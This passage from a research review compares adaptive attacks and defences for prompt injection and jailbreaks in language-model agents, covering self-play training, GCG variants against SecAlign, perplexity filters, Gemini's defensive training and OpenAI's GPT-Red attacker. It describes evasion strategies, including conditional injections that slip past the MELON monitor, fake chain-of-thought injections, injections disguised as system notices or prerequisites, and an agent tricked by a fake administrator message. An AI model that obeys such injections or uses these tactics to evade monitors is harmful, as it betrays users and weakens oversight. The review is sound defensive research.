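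Wang and colleagues conclude that the population of earlier attackers was critical, because Gemma's attack success rate was 6.6% without it. But SPAG, an earlier self-play method they adapted for comparison, pairs only the latest versions and also reached 5.4%. They infer that the attacks became more varied from a rising average distance between embeddings, but RL-Hammer's attacker scored well on this kind of measure by adding irrelevant questions.

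*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker more opportunities by letting it inject text at several points in one task and revise each attempt after seeing how the agent reacted to the last. The attacker and defender both start from Qwen3.5-9B, and both sometimes face earlier versions of their opponent. OpenAI's GPT-Red also trains its attacker against several defenders. In CoER's final stage, after co-training, stronger models perform the tasks against the trained attackers. The defender then learns to imitate 5,760 runs, most of them under attack, in which these models finished safely.

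In the table, "safe completion" is the share of attacked cases in which the agent finished the user's task and the attack failed. The second and third columns show results against an attacker from CoER's co-training. The last column shows results on AgentLAB, an outside benchmark in which GPT-5.4 wrote the attacks and could revise each one once.

| Training of Qwen3.5-9B | ASR, CoER's attacker | Safe completion | ASR, GPT-5.4 |
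|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 39.6% | 37.4% |
| RL against fixed templates | 31.0% | 46.7% | No figure |
| Co-training, latest opponents only | 28.1% | 52.9% | No figure |
| Co-training, earlier opponents included | 25.8% | 54.8% | 15.8% |
| The same, then imitation of safe runs | 0.2% | 76.2% | 14.1% |

Against CoER's own attacker, co-training lowered the attack success rate (ASR) only about five points more than RL on fixed templates, and imitation accounted for most of the reduction. Against GPT-5.4, co-training more than halved the ASR, while imitation barely changed it. The near-zero rate therefore depends heavily on testing with an attacker from the same training run as the attackers used to generate the safe runs. Imitation still helped against some outside attacks. On InjecAgent, a set of fixed injections, it cut the ASR from 17.4% to 2.0% when each injection began with a command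 to override earlier instructions.

Zhang and colleagues compared imitation data collected under fixed attacks with data collected under the trained attackers. Both sets contained safe runs from the same stronger models on the same tasks. Starting from the original model, imitation left an ASR of 15.0% with the fixed-attack data and 6.0% with the trained-attacker data. Starting from the co-trained model, the figures were 9.0% and 0.25%. The trained attackers clearly produced better training data, at least for resisting attackers of the same kind.

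Zhang and colleagues also kept training an attacker against the finished defender, and the attacker's success rate never rose above 0.59%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the attacker started at 0.36%, or fewer than one success in 200 attempts, and so had very little to learn from.

The defender can also run out of training signal. Under GRPO, it learns nothing from an injection that succeeds on every attempt, so an attacker can be too strong to be useful for training. ARLAS discards such cases. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026), which co-trains an attacker and a tool-using agent, bases each task's weight on how much the agent's rewards vary between attempts. Supervised training avoids the problem because the correct actions don't come from the defender's own attempts, which may be why it lowered ASR more than RL in both *PIPETTE* and *CoER*.

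Two other results suggest that stronger attackers produce more robust defenders. In CoER's co-training, having each side also train against earlier versions of its opponent raised the attacker's success rate against the original model from 57.4% to 65.7% and lowered the attack success rate against the defender from 28.5% to 26.4%, though in a single run. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) co-trained a 7-billion-parameter defender against jailbreaks and found it more robust with a 14-billion-parameter attacker than with a 7-billion-parameter one. A larger model may also write more varied attacks, so this comparison doesn't separate strength from variety.

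### Self-play on jailbreaks

Liu and colleagues trained one model, Self-RedTeam, to play both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites harmful requests to look innocent and harmless ones to look suspicious, and the defender loses points for refusing the harmless ones. They prove that if training reached a Nash equilibrium, where neither side could gain by changing its strategy alone, the reward model would rate every response safe. If some prompt still produced a harmful response, the attacker would use it, and the defender would then do better by refusing, which scores zero. Real training may not reach this equilibrium. For prompt injection, the same argument would guarantee only that the attacker's task fails, so the agent might still not finish the user's task.

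The most useful comparison is between self-play and training a defender by RL on a fixed set of attacks. On Qwen2.5 14B, the rate of harmful responses to adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak, a public test set, fell from 74.2% to 50.5% with fixed attacks and to 37.2% with self-play. On DAN, a set of human-written jailbreaks, the rate was about 10% with both methods. Self-play also halved PAIR's success rate, from 21.8% to 10.8%, but X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several turns, still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%. The self-play attacker's strategies stayed more varied than those of an attacker facing a fixed model, with no tactic accounting for more than 30% of its attacks.

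It's unclear how much jailbreak training would help an agent. *MAGIC* (2026) alternates between training an attacker and a separate defender on jailbreaks. Zhang and colleagues tested the defender on their injection tasks, where it followed 18.6% of the adaptive injections and completed only 25.5% of tasks when there was no attack. They didn't test the model from which the defender was trained, so the low completion rate may have little to do with the jailbreak training.

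Liu and colleagues also compared self-play with targeted latent adversarial training, a gradient-based defence from Sheshadri and colleagues. Latent training nearly eliminated harmful responses, but it also reduced the share of XSTest's harmless requests that the models answered, from 92.4% to 0.4% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 94.8% to 55.2% on Qwen2.5 7B. Self-play kept that share at about 95% on both models but allowed more harmful responses. The training settings may partly explain such a large drop on Llama, since Sheshadri and colleagues' own Llama 3 model still complied with 99.8% of ordinary harmless requests.

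## Tests of finished defences by gradients, trained attackers and people

Attacks on finished defences can show whether a low attack success rate (ASR) under one kind of attacker predicts a low rate under another. If it did, a developer could test a model with whichever attack takes the least compute. These tests provide less evidence about gradient-based training itself, because StruQ, SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign, the trained defences that researchers have attacked most, were trained on fixed templates.

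### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. They chose from four kinds of attack: GCG, an RL attacker, a genetic search in which a language model rewrites injections, and a competition among human attackers. For each defence they picked the attacks they thought most likely to work, so no defence faced all four. They set no tight limit on computing power, arguing that a defence isn't secure if a cluster of GPUs can break it in a day.

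The genetic search could send up to 800 queries for each of 80 AgentDojo cases. The table shows its results on two models with different defences. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted data. Protect AI, PIGuard, PromptGuard and Model Armor are filters that scan for injections. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request, and raises an alarm if both runs make the same tool call.

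| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, search | Gemini's benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74.2% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75.3% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73.2% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39.2% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39.2% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72.2% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 58.8% |
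| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 57.7% |

On GPT-5 Mini, the static attack failed every time in all eight set-ups, while the search succeeded in 47% to 81% of cases. A static test alone would have ranked all eight as equally secure. On Gemini, the two defences that stopped the static attack completely also had the lowest success rates under the search, but those rates were still 71% and 89%. PIGuard resisted the search best, but it reduced Gemini's benign utility by nearly half. Successful searches on Gemini needed a median of 13 to 46 queries, depending on the defence, far fewer than the 800 allowed.

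The search succeeded more often against MELON once the attacker knew how the defence worked. On Llama 3.3 70B, it reached an attack success rate of 76% without that knowledge, because some injections happened to trigger the malicious tool call only in the real run. After Nasr and colleagues described MELON to the model writing the injections, the model soon began writing conditional ones. These called for the attacker's action during the user's task and something harmless during a summary, and the attack success rate rose to 95%.

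The RL attacker had a 100% success rate against both StruQ and Circuit Breakers, a jailbreak defence that trains a model to disrupt its own internal representations of harmful output. Data Sentinel is a detector that checks whether a text stops a model from repeating a secret key. Against it, the attacker redirected the model to a different task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

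Only one of these tests, the one against RPO, used GCG, so the study's results don't show how gradient attacks compare with the others in general. RPO is a jailbreak defence that uses gradients to optimise a protective prompt against a set of attacks. This makes it the closest of the 12 defences to gradient-based adversarial training, though it changes a prompt rather than the model's weights. GCG succeeded against it 96% of the time and the RL attacker 98%. The two attacks had similar objectives, because the RL attacker's score included the probability of the harmful target text. The RL attacker's published example against RPO is a readable request for help with a spy thriller.

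Nasr and colleagues left out defences that make an agent commit to a plan before it reads any untrusted data. In most of their scenarios, no injection can make such an agent carry out the attacker's task, although planning ahead also limits which tasks the agent can do. Their results therefore apply to defences that let untrusted text influence what the agent does next.

### People compared with the genetic search

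More than 500 people entered the competition, which offered $20,000 in prizes. Competitors typed an injection into a web page, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and revised their text. They did not know the model's real name or whether it had a defence. They had no access to gradients, but they got far more feedback than an attacker who plants text in an email would get.

People and the genetic search attacked the same 29 scenarios, each a combination of a model, a defence and an AgentDojo task. In every scenario at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them with 800 queries per scenario. That comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred worked independently on a scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. A skilled person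 was therefore roughly as effective as the search, and much of the crowd's advantage probably came from its size and variety.

Most individual submissions failed. In one task on an undefended GPT-5 Mini, only 0.2% succeeded, so a developer who measured the average success rate would have judged the model very safe, even though someone eventually broke it.

The defences' effects on these rates also varied. MELON cut the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4% on one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the share on Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 28.8% to 43.7% with Spotlighting. Spotlighting may not have caused this rise, because competitors attacked the same task with and without the defence and could have reused on one what they had learned on the other. Competitors also attacked each defence on only one pair of user task and attacker's task, which is too few to estimate how well it works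 in general.

### Stronger gradient attacks on SecAlign

Tests of SecAlign show how much a white-box result can depend on the attack used. SecAlign's developers reported that their best optimised attack succeeded in 8% of cases against Llama 3 8B. Two outside groups got similar rates with ordinary GCG, then found much more effective attacks with the same access to the weights.

Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, first tested whether gradients were helping GCG. On 50 examples, they compared it with a version that picked its candidate token swaps at random, with the same number of swaps and rounds. Averaged over several starting points, the two versions reached about the same loss. Against this defence, GCG was in effect a random search, even though it required the model's weights.

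Their own attack, ASTRA, uses the model's attention instead. When a language model produces a token, each of its attention heads spreads a total weight of 1 over all the earlier tokens, and a token with more weight has more influence on that head's output. If $a_{h,j}$ is the weight that head h gives to token j, and J is the set of tokens in the attacker's instruction, ASTRA looks for surrounding tokens that minimise

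$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{att}}=\sum_h w_h\Big(1-\sum_{j\in J}a_{h,j}\Big)$$

The loss is zero when every head it includes attends only to the attacker's instruction. The factor w_h measures how strongly small changes in a head's attention affect the probability of the reply the attacker wants, and ASTRA ignores the three quarters of heads with the least effect. After 350 rounds on this loss, ASTRA switches to 150 rounds of ordinary GCG, so the first stage mainly gives GCG a better starting point.

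With 20 optimised tokens, GCG succeeded in 12.5% of 40 cases on the Llama model with SecAlign, and ASTRA in 20%. With 35 tokens, the rates were 45% and 72.5%. On Mistral 7B, GCG reached 32.5% and ASTRA 75% with 20 tokens. The 35-token attacks could place tokens before the malicious instruction as well as after it, so position may have helped as much as length. The defence's apparent strength on Llama depended partly on limiting attacks to 20 tokens at the end of the text, which a real attacker has no reason to do.

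Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, found another way to improve GCG's starting point. Defensive training changes a model gradually, and developers can save copies, called checkpoints, along the way. Checkpoint-GCG attacks an early checkpoint, which is still easy to break, then uses the successful suffix as the starting point for attacking the next one, and repeats this until it reaches the finished model. Across three models trained with SecAlign, it succeeded in up to 96% of cases. Ordinary GCG succeeded in 6% of cases on Llama 3 8B, and giving it as many steps as Checkpoint-GCG made little difference.

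Outside attackers may not need a developer's checkpoints if the original and defended weights are both public, because they can create substitutes by blending the two in different proportions. Yang and colleagues did this in 51 stages and succeeded in 18 of 20 cases. They also optimised one suffix on ten training prompts against SecAlign's Llama 3 8B and used it unchanged on Meta-SecAlign-8B, a newer defence on a newer version of Llama. It worked 63.9% of the time without any access to that model. Suffixes made on Mistral and Qwen never worked on it, so this kind of transfer may require closely related models.

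In most of these tests, the attacker tried to make the model print one particular word. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) criticises the original evaluations of StruQ and SecAlign for relying mainly on the instruction to print that word. On a benchmark with more varied tasks, a version of GCG adapted to the two defences scored about 0.20 higher than ordinary GCG, on a scale from 0 to 1.

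### Readable attacks on the same defences

The table compares how SecAlign and its successor, Meta-SecAlign, perform against different attackers. The rates for fixed templates come from *TopicAttack* (2025), and those for GCG and RL-Hammer on Meta-SecAlign come from Wen and colleagues. In *SecOPD* (2026), Peng, Lian and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B with Meta-SecAlign's recipe and attacked it with PISmith.

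| Attack | What the attacker uses | Defended model | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fixed, readable templates | Nothing from the target | SecAlign, three models | 0.1% to 4.2% |
| GCG, 20 tokens | Weights | SecAlign, Llama 3 8B | 6% and 12.5% in two studies |
| ASTRA, 35 tokens | Weights | SecAlign, Llama 3 8B | 72.5% |
| Checkpoint-GCG with blended weights | Weights from before and after training | SecAlign, Llama 3 8B | 90% |
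| GCG | Weights | Meta-SecAlign, 8B and 70B | 21% and 5% |
| RL-Hammer, trained on the 8B model | Whether each injection worked on the 8B model | Meta-SecAlign, 8B and 70B | 98% and 99% |
| Genetic search | Replies and tool results | Meta-SecAlign, 70B | 96% |
| PISmith, ASR@10 | Whether the reply fulfils the goal | Meta-SecAlign's recipe, Qwen3.6-27B | 94% |

The tasks and numbers of attempts differ between studies, so small differences between their results are not meaningful. Wen and colleagues' tests give the most useful comparison because they used the same 100 cases for GCG and RL-Hammer. Judging by GCG's success rates, the 70B model seems four times as hard to break as the 8B model. But RL-Hammer's attacker, which was trained on the 8B model and never queried the 70B model, broke both almost every time with readable injections.

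GCG was a poor test partly because it was weak even without a defence. On the undefended Llama 3.1 8B, it succeeded in 32% of cases, while a fixed, hand-written template succeeded in 46%. When an attack does this badly on an undefended model, its failure against a defended one doesn't show that the defended model is secure. GCG's results also vary with the set-up. Its success rate on the 70B model was much higher in Chen and colleagues' own tests.

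For this family of defences, resistance to GCG therefore didn't predict resistance to readable attacks, or even to other gradient attacks. Both predictions failed because a low attack success rate can mean either that few effective attacks exist or that the search didn't find them.

The success rate of one readable attack doesn't reliably predict that of another either. When Wen and colleagues trained their attacker on GPT-4o instead, together with the undefended Llama, it succeeded in 70% of cases against the 70B model but only 14% against the 8B model. An attacker trained on the undefended Llama alone succeeded in 2% of cases against the 70B model and 43% against the 8B model. Which model seemed safer therefore depended on the attacker, so testing with only one could have been misleading.

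### SecOPD and a staged attacker

In SecOPD, the model being trained answers a prompt that contains an injection. A frozen copy of the original model is given the same prompt without the injection and computes the probability it would have assigned to each token of that answer. Training then makes a token more likely if the copy gave it a higher probability than the model did, and less likely if the copy gave it a lower one. This way, training can reinforce the part of an answer that serves the user and discourage the part that obeys the attacker.

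Peng and colleagues compared it with Meta-SecAlign's recipe and with a defence that uses GRPO with a single reward for each whole answer. All three started from Qwen3.6-27B. The delimiter attack imitates the markers between messages with similar tokens, which it finds using the model's embeddings.

| Test | No defence | Meta-SecAlign's recipe | GRPO | SecOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP, static | 99.4% | 28.9% | 15.0% | 1.3% |
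| SEP, delimiter attack | 99.0% | 5.5% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| SEP, PISmith (ASR@10) | 97.9% | 94.0% | 61.2% | 9.0% |
| AgentDojo, static | 26.7% | 5.5% | 0.7% | 4.7% |

The delimiter attack uses white-box information and adapts to the model, but its 5.5% success rate against Meta-SecAlign's recipe was far below PISmith's 94%. The static and delimiter attacks still ranked the three defences in the same order as PISmith did on SEP. GRPO did clearly best on the static AgentDojo test, although PISmith still broke that model in most SEP cases. GRPO's low attack success rate on AgentDojo may be partly due to lost ability, since its benign utility there fell from 92.8% to 82.5%, compared with 90.7% for SecOPD.

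SecOPD's rate of 9.0% came from an attacker trained directly against it. This test is demanding, but it can fail for the same reason as GCG. An RL attacker that never succeeds during training has nothing to learn from, so a final ASR of 0% is weak evidence that the target is robust.

In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), Yin, Jin and colleagues found this problem with two recent OpenAI models. PISmith and RL-Hammer, trained against GPT-5.6-Luna or the more robust GPT-5.6-Terra, never succeeded on AgentDyn. Yin and colleagues then used PISmith's algorithm to train a 4-billion-parameter attacker in stages, first against GPT-5-nano, then Luna and finally Terra. Before each stage, they checked that the attacker already succeeded occasionally against the next target. This change in training alone raised ASR@10 from zero to 93.8% on Luna and 45.0% on Terra.

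The attacker's success depended heavily on the sequence of targets. The two-stage attacker that started with GPT-5-nano reached an ASR@10 of 87.5% on Luna, but starting with GPT-4o-mini gave only 1.4%. Skipping Luna reduced the rate on Terra from 45.0% to 1.6%. A developer could easily have tried one of the less effective sequences and mistaken the low success rate for robustness.

The attacker trained against Terra also worked on models it had never queried in training. Its success rate within ten attempts (ASR@10) was 47.3% on GPT-6-Luna, 21.8% on Gemini-3.6-flash and 95.4% on a DeepSeek model, while AgentDyn's default static attack never succeeded on any of the three. Against Qwen3.6-27B with SecOPD, the trained attacker succeeded on 49.0% of single attempts and had an ASR@10 of 87.1%, while the static attack's success rate was 3.6% and the same attacker without RL training never succeeded.

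The gap between 9.0% and 87.1% reflects a difference in benchmarks as well as attackers. PISmith's test used SEP, where the model answers a single prompt, as in SecOPD's training. AgentDyn requires long sequences of tool calls, which that training didn't include. Yin and colleagues didn't test undefended Qwen3.6-27B with the staged attacker, so their results don't show how much protection SecOPD added. They do show that a defended model can resist a specially trained attacker on one benchmark and still fail against a readable attack from another source when the model runs as an agent.

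The staged attacker might also find weaknesses in defences that earlier RL attackers rarely broke, such as the SecPO models, but Yin and colleagues didn't test those. They suggest using their attacker for adversarial training, and its ability to improve supports the idea. After further training against Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2, its ASR@10 on that model rose from 35.5% to 82.3%, and it reached 73.9% on the next version without more training.

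### The form of successful injections

The successful injections that Nasr and colleagues print from their search and RL attackers are readable. They often present the attacker's task as a prerequisite for the user's, such as logging a request or checking permissions. Others imitate a system notice or a reminder from the user. These are hard for the filters to detect because similar sentences appear in legitimate business email, and a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of harmless text.

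The search also tried less natural forms, including Base64 and other encodings, deliberate misspellings, several languages and computer code, so a language-model attacker doesn't always write fluent prose. Every strategy Nasr and colleagues noticed was already in the research literature or on the internet, which suggests that combining known strategies skilfully and testing repeatedly matter more than finding new ones.

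The injections from the human competition aren't a representative sample of what criminals would write. Each success earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens used, and the shortest successful injection in each challenge won an extra prize. Competitors therefore had a reason to keep their text short, but a criminal can make a malicious email any length.

Security researchers have also demonstrated injections on commercial products. Peng and colleagues cite cases in which injected text made Anthropic's computer-using agent download and run malware, and others in which it extracted private Slack messages and conversations with a Google assistant. The weights of these systems weren't public, so the researchers couldn't have computed gradients on them. They could have used suffixes optimised on open models, but an attacker who can write a convincing instruction has little need for them.

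Unreadable suffixes have a further disadvantage, because a simple filter can detect many of them. The filter runs the incoming text through a language model and computes its perplexity,

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\Big)$$

where n is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gives to each one after reading those before it. Wen and colleagues' filter caught most of GCG's injections, whose unrelated tokens give them a high perplexity, and none of RL-Hammer's.

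A short suffix can go unnoticed in a long document because perplexity is averaged over all the tokens. Suppose ordinary tokens have a probability of 1 in 20 and those in a GCG suffix 1 in 10,000. A 20-token suffix has a perplexity of 10,000 by itself, but if it follows 180 tokens of prose, the whole text has a perplexity of only about 37. A filter can avoid this by checking short stretches separately, but then it may also flag account numbers, code and unusual names, which agents often need to read.

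Attackers can also make gradient attacks more fluent by adding a penalty for improbable text to the loss, as in a variant of GCG that Pandya and colleagues describe. A perplexity filter can still stop many ordinary GCG suffixes before the model reads them, which makes training the model to resist them less valuable. The filter does not stop a well-written note that asks the agent to send an email first.

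## What developers of deployed models report

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have the weights of their own models, so they could train against gradient attacks. OpenAI and Google instead describe training mostly on attacks written by language models. Anthropic uses injections in simulated web pages and doesn't say how it produces them. None of these accounts compares the finished model with a copy trained on gradient attacks, so they show what the companies found practical but not which adversary makes a model more robust.

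### Suffixes and sentences in Gemini's training

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.0 and trained Gemini 2.5. In the tests, the agent's conversation contained a private detail such as a passport number, and an attack succeeded if the agent sent it out in an email or calendar entry. The attacker didn't know the detail or the conversation, so one injection had to work across many conversations it had not been optimised on.

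Three attackers searched for such injections. Actor-Critic and Beam Search are grey-box attacks guided by the probability that the target will make the function call the attacker wants. In Actor-Critic, one language model proposes an injection and another suggests improvements. Beam Search starts from a plain request and appends random tokens, keeping those that raise the probability. The third attacker, a version of TAP, uses only the target's output. It ranks failed injections by how many edits would turn that output into the desired function call, because a judge model had trouble ranking them.

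Beam Search produces suffixes like GCG's without using gradients. In preliminary tests, it was more efficient than GCG at finding suffixes that worked across different prompts, so Shi and colleagues dropped GCG.

The training data for Gemini 2.5 drew on all three attackers. A language model adapted their successful injections to new scenarios, producing many thousands more. To get safe responses for Gemini to imitate, the researchers added a warning about private data after the retrieved text, then kept only responses that ignored the injection and did what the user had asked. They combined this supervised training with reinforcement learning.

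The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) of each attacker's best injection, first on Gemini 2.0 and then on Gemini 2.5. Training included the email tool but not the calendar tool, and the attackers optimised their injections against each model separately.

| Attacker | What it learns from the target | Email | Calendar |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | Outputs | 99.8% to 53.6% | 100% to 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | Token probabilities | 66.2% to 40.8% | 96.8% to 59.6% |
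| Beam Search | Token probabilities | 74.8% to 4.2% | 98.6% to 0% |

The six rates fell by an average of 47 percentage points. Much of this came from Beam Search, whose rates fell by an average of 85 points, compared with 29 for the two attackers that write sentences. Gemini apparently learned to resist unreadable suffixes much more easily than readable injections, even though its training drew on both.

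This is only indirect evidence about gradient attacks, since none were used, and Gemini 2.5 differs from Gemini 2.0 in much more than its defensive training. Shi and colleagues think its greater capability probably reduced the gains against readable attacks, because a model that follows instructions better can also be easier to attack. Beam Search may also have failed because the target's probabilities no longer guided it well. When the researchers put other defences around Gemini 2.0, attacks optimised against the defended model did worse than attacks carried over from the undefended one in 8 of 24 cases.

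Gemini 2.5 looked much safer in a static test. On 1,799 prompts with injections optimised against Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%, even though none of the five tools involved had appeared in the defensive training. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had relied on this test alone.

In the calendar scenario, a warning in the prompt also reduced TAP's success rate more than the training did. Telling Gemini 2.0 not to reveal private information limited the rate to 10.8%, and combining the warning with the training limited it to 6.2%. But such a warning could stop the agent from sharing information when the user wants it to.

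### OpenAI's attacker for the Atlas browser

OpenAI has worked on RL attackers since at least 2024, when *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* covered both jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection. Scoring the injections was difficult because they can aim at almost any unwanted behaviour, and no single grader can score them all.

In December 2025, OpenAI described an attacker trained with reinforcement learning to target the agent in its Atlas browser. The attacker has no access to the agent's weights or gradients. While reasoning about an attack, it can send a draft prompt injection to a simulator, which runs the agent and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the injection, often several times, before submitting it.

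OpenAI gives three reasons for using RL. First, RL can learn from delayed rewards, which is useful because a harmful task such as a bank transfer may take many steps, with success or failure clear only at the end. Second, an attacker built on a frontier model improves as frontier models do. Third, repeated attempts with feedback resemble how human attackers work, and a developer can scale them up with more compute.

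In OpenAI's published example, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on attacks like this one and released it to all Atlas users. The company also strengthened the surrounding safeguards in the same update. It published no attack success rates from before or after the update, so the effect of the training is unknown.

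### How GPT-Red works

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, extends this approach from one browser agent to a wide range of tasks. The attacker started as a copy of GPT-5.5, and its training used roughly as much compute as the RL stage of a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI argues that existing collections of attacks, whether from people, prompted models or real incidents, are too small, so a model trained on them can learn to resist those attacks and remain vulnerable to an attacker who adapts.

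Each round of training works as follows:

1. The system chooses a task, a defender model and a place for the injection, such as one search result, an email or an unprotected file.
2. The attacker receives a goal, such as sending private data to an outside server. It usually also sees the user's latest message and the original content of the place it can edit.
3. The attacker writes an injection to a file and tries it on the defender through a query tool. The tool returns the defender's response, feedback from judge models and often the log-likelihoods of the tokens. The attacker can revise the injection and try again before submitting a final version.
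4. Programs and language models check that the final injection respects the attacker's limits, such as the length and format of a real tool response. An invalid injection gets a reward of 0.
5. The system inserts the injection and lets the defender continue. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task.
6. RL updates both models.

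OpenAI calls the attacker's access black-box, but the attacker uses log-likelihoods, which are a grey-box signal. An outsider usually can't see them or have judge models score each draft. An outsider could still use the finished attack, because it has to fit in a web page, file or tool response. With an embedding attack, the developer can't assume that an outsider could use the result.

The query tool also lets an attacker revise one attack over a series of queries. In a test with an untrained attacker, this succeeded more often than making the same number of independent attempts. GPT-Red can write programs that try many variants at once.

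Early attackers trained against only one defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks, a form of mode collapse also seen in smaller RL systems. OpenAI therefore trained the attacker against a varied population of defenders. In one experiment with nine frozen defenders, injections that broke one model did not always break the others, which suggests that the attacker was adapting to each model's weaknesses. In another, an attacker trained against a fixed defender became good at breaking it but did worse against others.

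The attackers also exploited flaws in the scoring. In one task, the system prompt banned emoji and other symbols, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The checking program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. A defender trained on such cases may learn more about the grader's mistakes than about prompt injection. OpenAI acknowledges that such errors keep any model from a perfect score on some tests.

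### OpenAI's view of suffix attacks

OpenAI describes methods that optimise adversarial suffixes as "distinct and complementary" to GPT-Red. It gives three drawbacks: they often need white-box access, they send many queries to the defender, and their attacks transfer poorly to new models and settings. (The works it cites for this include PAIR and TAP, which need no gradients and write readable prompts.)

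Poor transfer is a better reason for OpenAI to choose GPT-Red over gradient attacks such as GCG than their need for white-box access or many queries. OpenAI has white-box access to its own models, and GPT-Red's training also takes a great many queries. OpenAI wants an attacker that it can use on a new model or task without starting again, whereas GCG has to run a new search unless an old suffix happens to work. However, an attack that doesn't transfer can still be useful in training, because the developer can compute a new one for each version of the model. OpenAI reports no experiment that adds gradient attacks to GPT-Red's training, so it is unclear whether they would complement it.

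OpenAI compared three language-model attackers in a smaller experiment on direct prompt injection, in which the attacker writes a message to the model itself. A higher-priority message sets a rule, such as never revealing a PIN, and the attacker tries to make the model break it. The first attacker was a prompted model with fixed weights, the second was the same kind of model with the query tool, and the third was trained by RL alongside the defender. Training against the third gave the fastest improvement and the best final robustness on held-out tests.

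This supports training the attacker as well as the defender, but the test set may favour that method. OpenAI measured average robustness on its direct-injection benchmarks. It describes six, and five of them contain attacks from its own automated attackers, most of which were trained. Only one benchmark comes from outside OpenAI. A defender trained against a similar attacker would have an advantage on most of these benchmarks. The comparison also doesn't include a defender trained against gradient attacks.

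### GPT-Red compared with people

To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI recreated the scenarios of a public prompt injection competition from late 2025. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios or goals. OpenAI replaced the human-written injections with ones GPT-Red wrote, and tested both sets on GPT-5.1. GPT-Red's injections succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the human-written ones in 13%.

Some of this difference comes from GPT-Red's access to the defender. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as people when it wrote a single injection without querying the target, and much better with the query tool. Training also helped, since GPT-Red had a higher ASR than GPT-5.5 after the same number of queries. OpenAI also notes that people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

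In a second test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 used the same tools to attempt ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent. Over three runs each, they made similar progress on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that was running a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation of the agent, then sent the real one its attack disguised as a message from a trusted administrator. The attack got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 to sell at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. The attack was ordinary text and needed no access to the real agent's weights, but an outsider would seldom have such a close simulation to practise on.

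### GPT-5.6 under familiar and unfamiliar attacks

OpenAI then used GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. It had done the same with earlier versions of the attacker since GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.3 (its two accounts differ on which). The table separates results by who or what wrote the attacks.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Source of the attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injections in held-out tasks | GPT-Red | 0.05% of attempts succeeded |
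| Indirect injections in the competition's scenarios | GPT-Red, with queries to GPT-5.6 | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Held-out attacks, datasets and coding tasks | GPT-Red, including its strongest stored attacks | The model resisted between just over 50% and 89% |
| Fake chain-of-thought attacks | An attacker that specialised in them | 4.1% succeeded |
| Injections from the competition | People, before GPT-5.6 existed | None succeeded, after OpenAI corrected one grading error |

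The third row looks much worse than the first because OpenAI chose harder cases. It sorted some of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also excluded one dataset from each type of task, and all agentic coding tasks, from training. These results are better evidence than the 0.05% that the training carries over to new cases, although the attacks still came from GPT-Red.

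In a fake chain-of-thought attack, the injected text imitates the defender's reasoning, and the defender continues as if that reasoning were its own. An early version of GPT-Red discovered this strategy. OpenAI's announcement reports success rates of over 95% on GPT-5.1 and under 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's benchmark of stored attacks, the rates were 94.8% on GPT-5.1 and 4.1% on GPT-5.6. Many other things changed between those models, but such a large fall in one attack's success rate makes training on that attack a likely cause.

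The only human-written injections in the table are static ones written for earlier models, so their failure on GPT-5.6 doesn't show that people couldn't write new ones that work. The adaptive tests are limited because GPT-Red was the attacker, and the choice of attacker can matter a good deal. The CoER defender, for example, resisted an attacker from its own training far better than it resisted GPT-5.4. In outside tests of the GPT-5.6 family, the attacker that Yin and colleagues trained in stages still found readable injections that worked on GPT-5.6-Terra.

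OpenAI also says that GPT-5.6's normal capabilities were unaffected and that the company tested whether the model refused too many legitimate requests, but its announcement gives no figures for either. Most of the attack sets are OpenAI's own, so outsiders can't easily repeat the measurements or see which attack strategies the sets omit.

### Claude's training and safeguards

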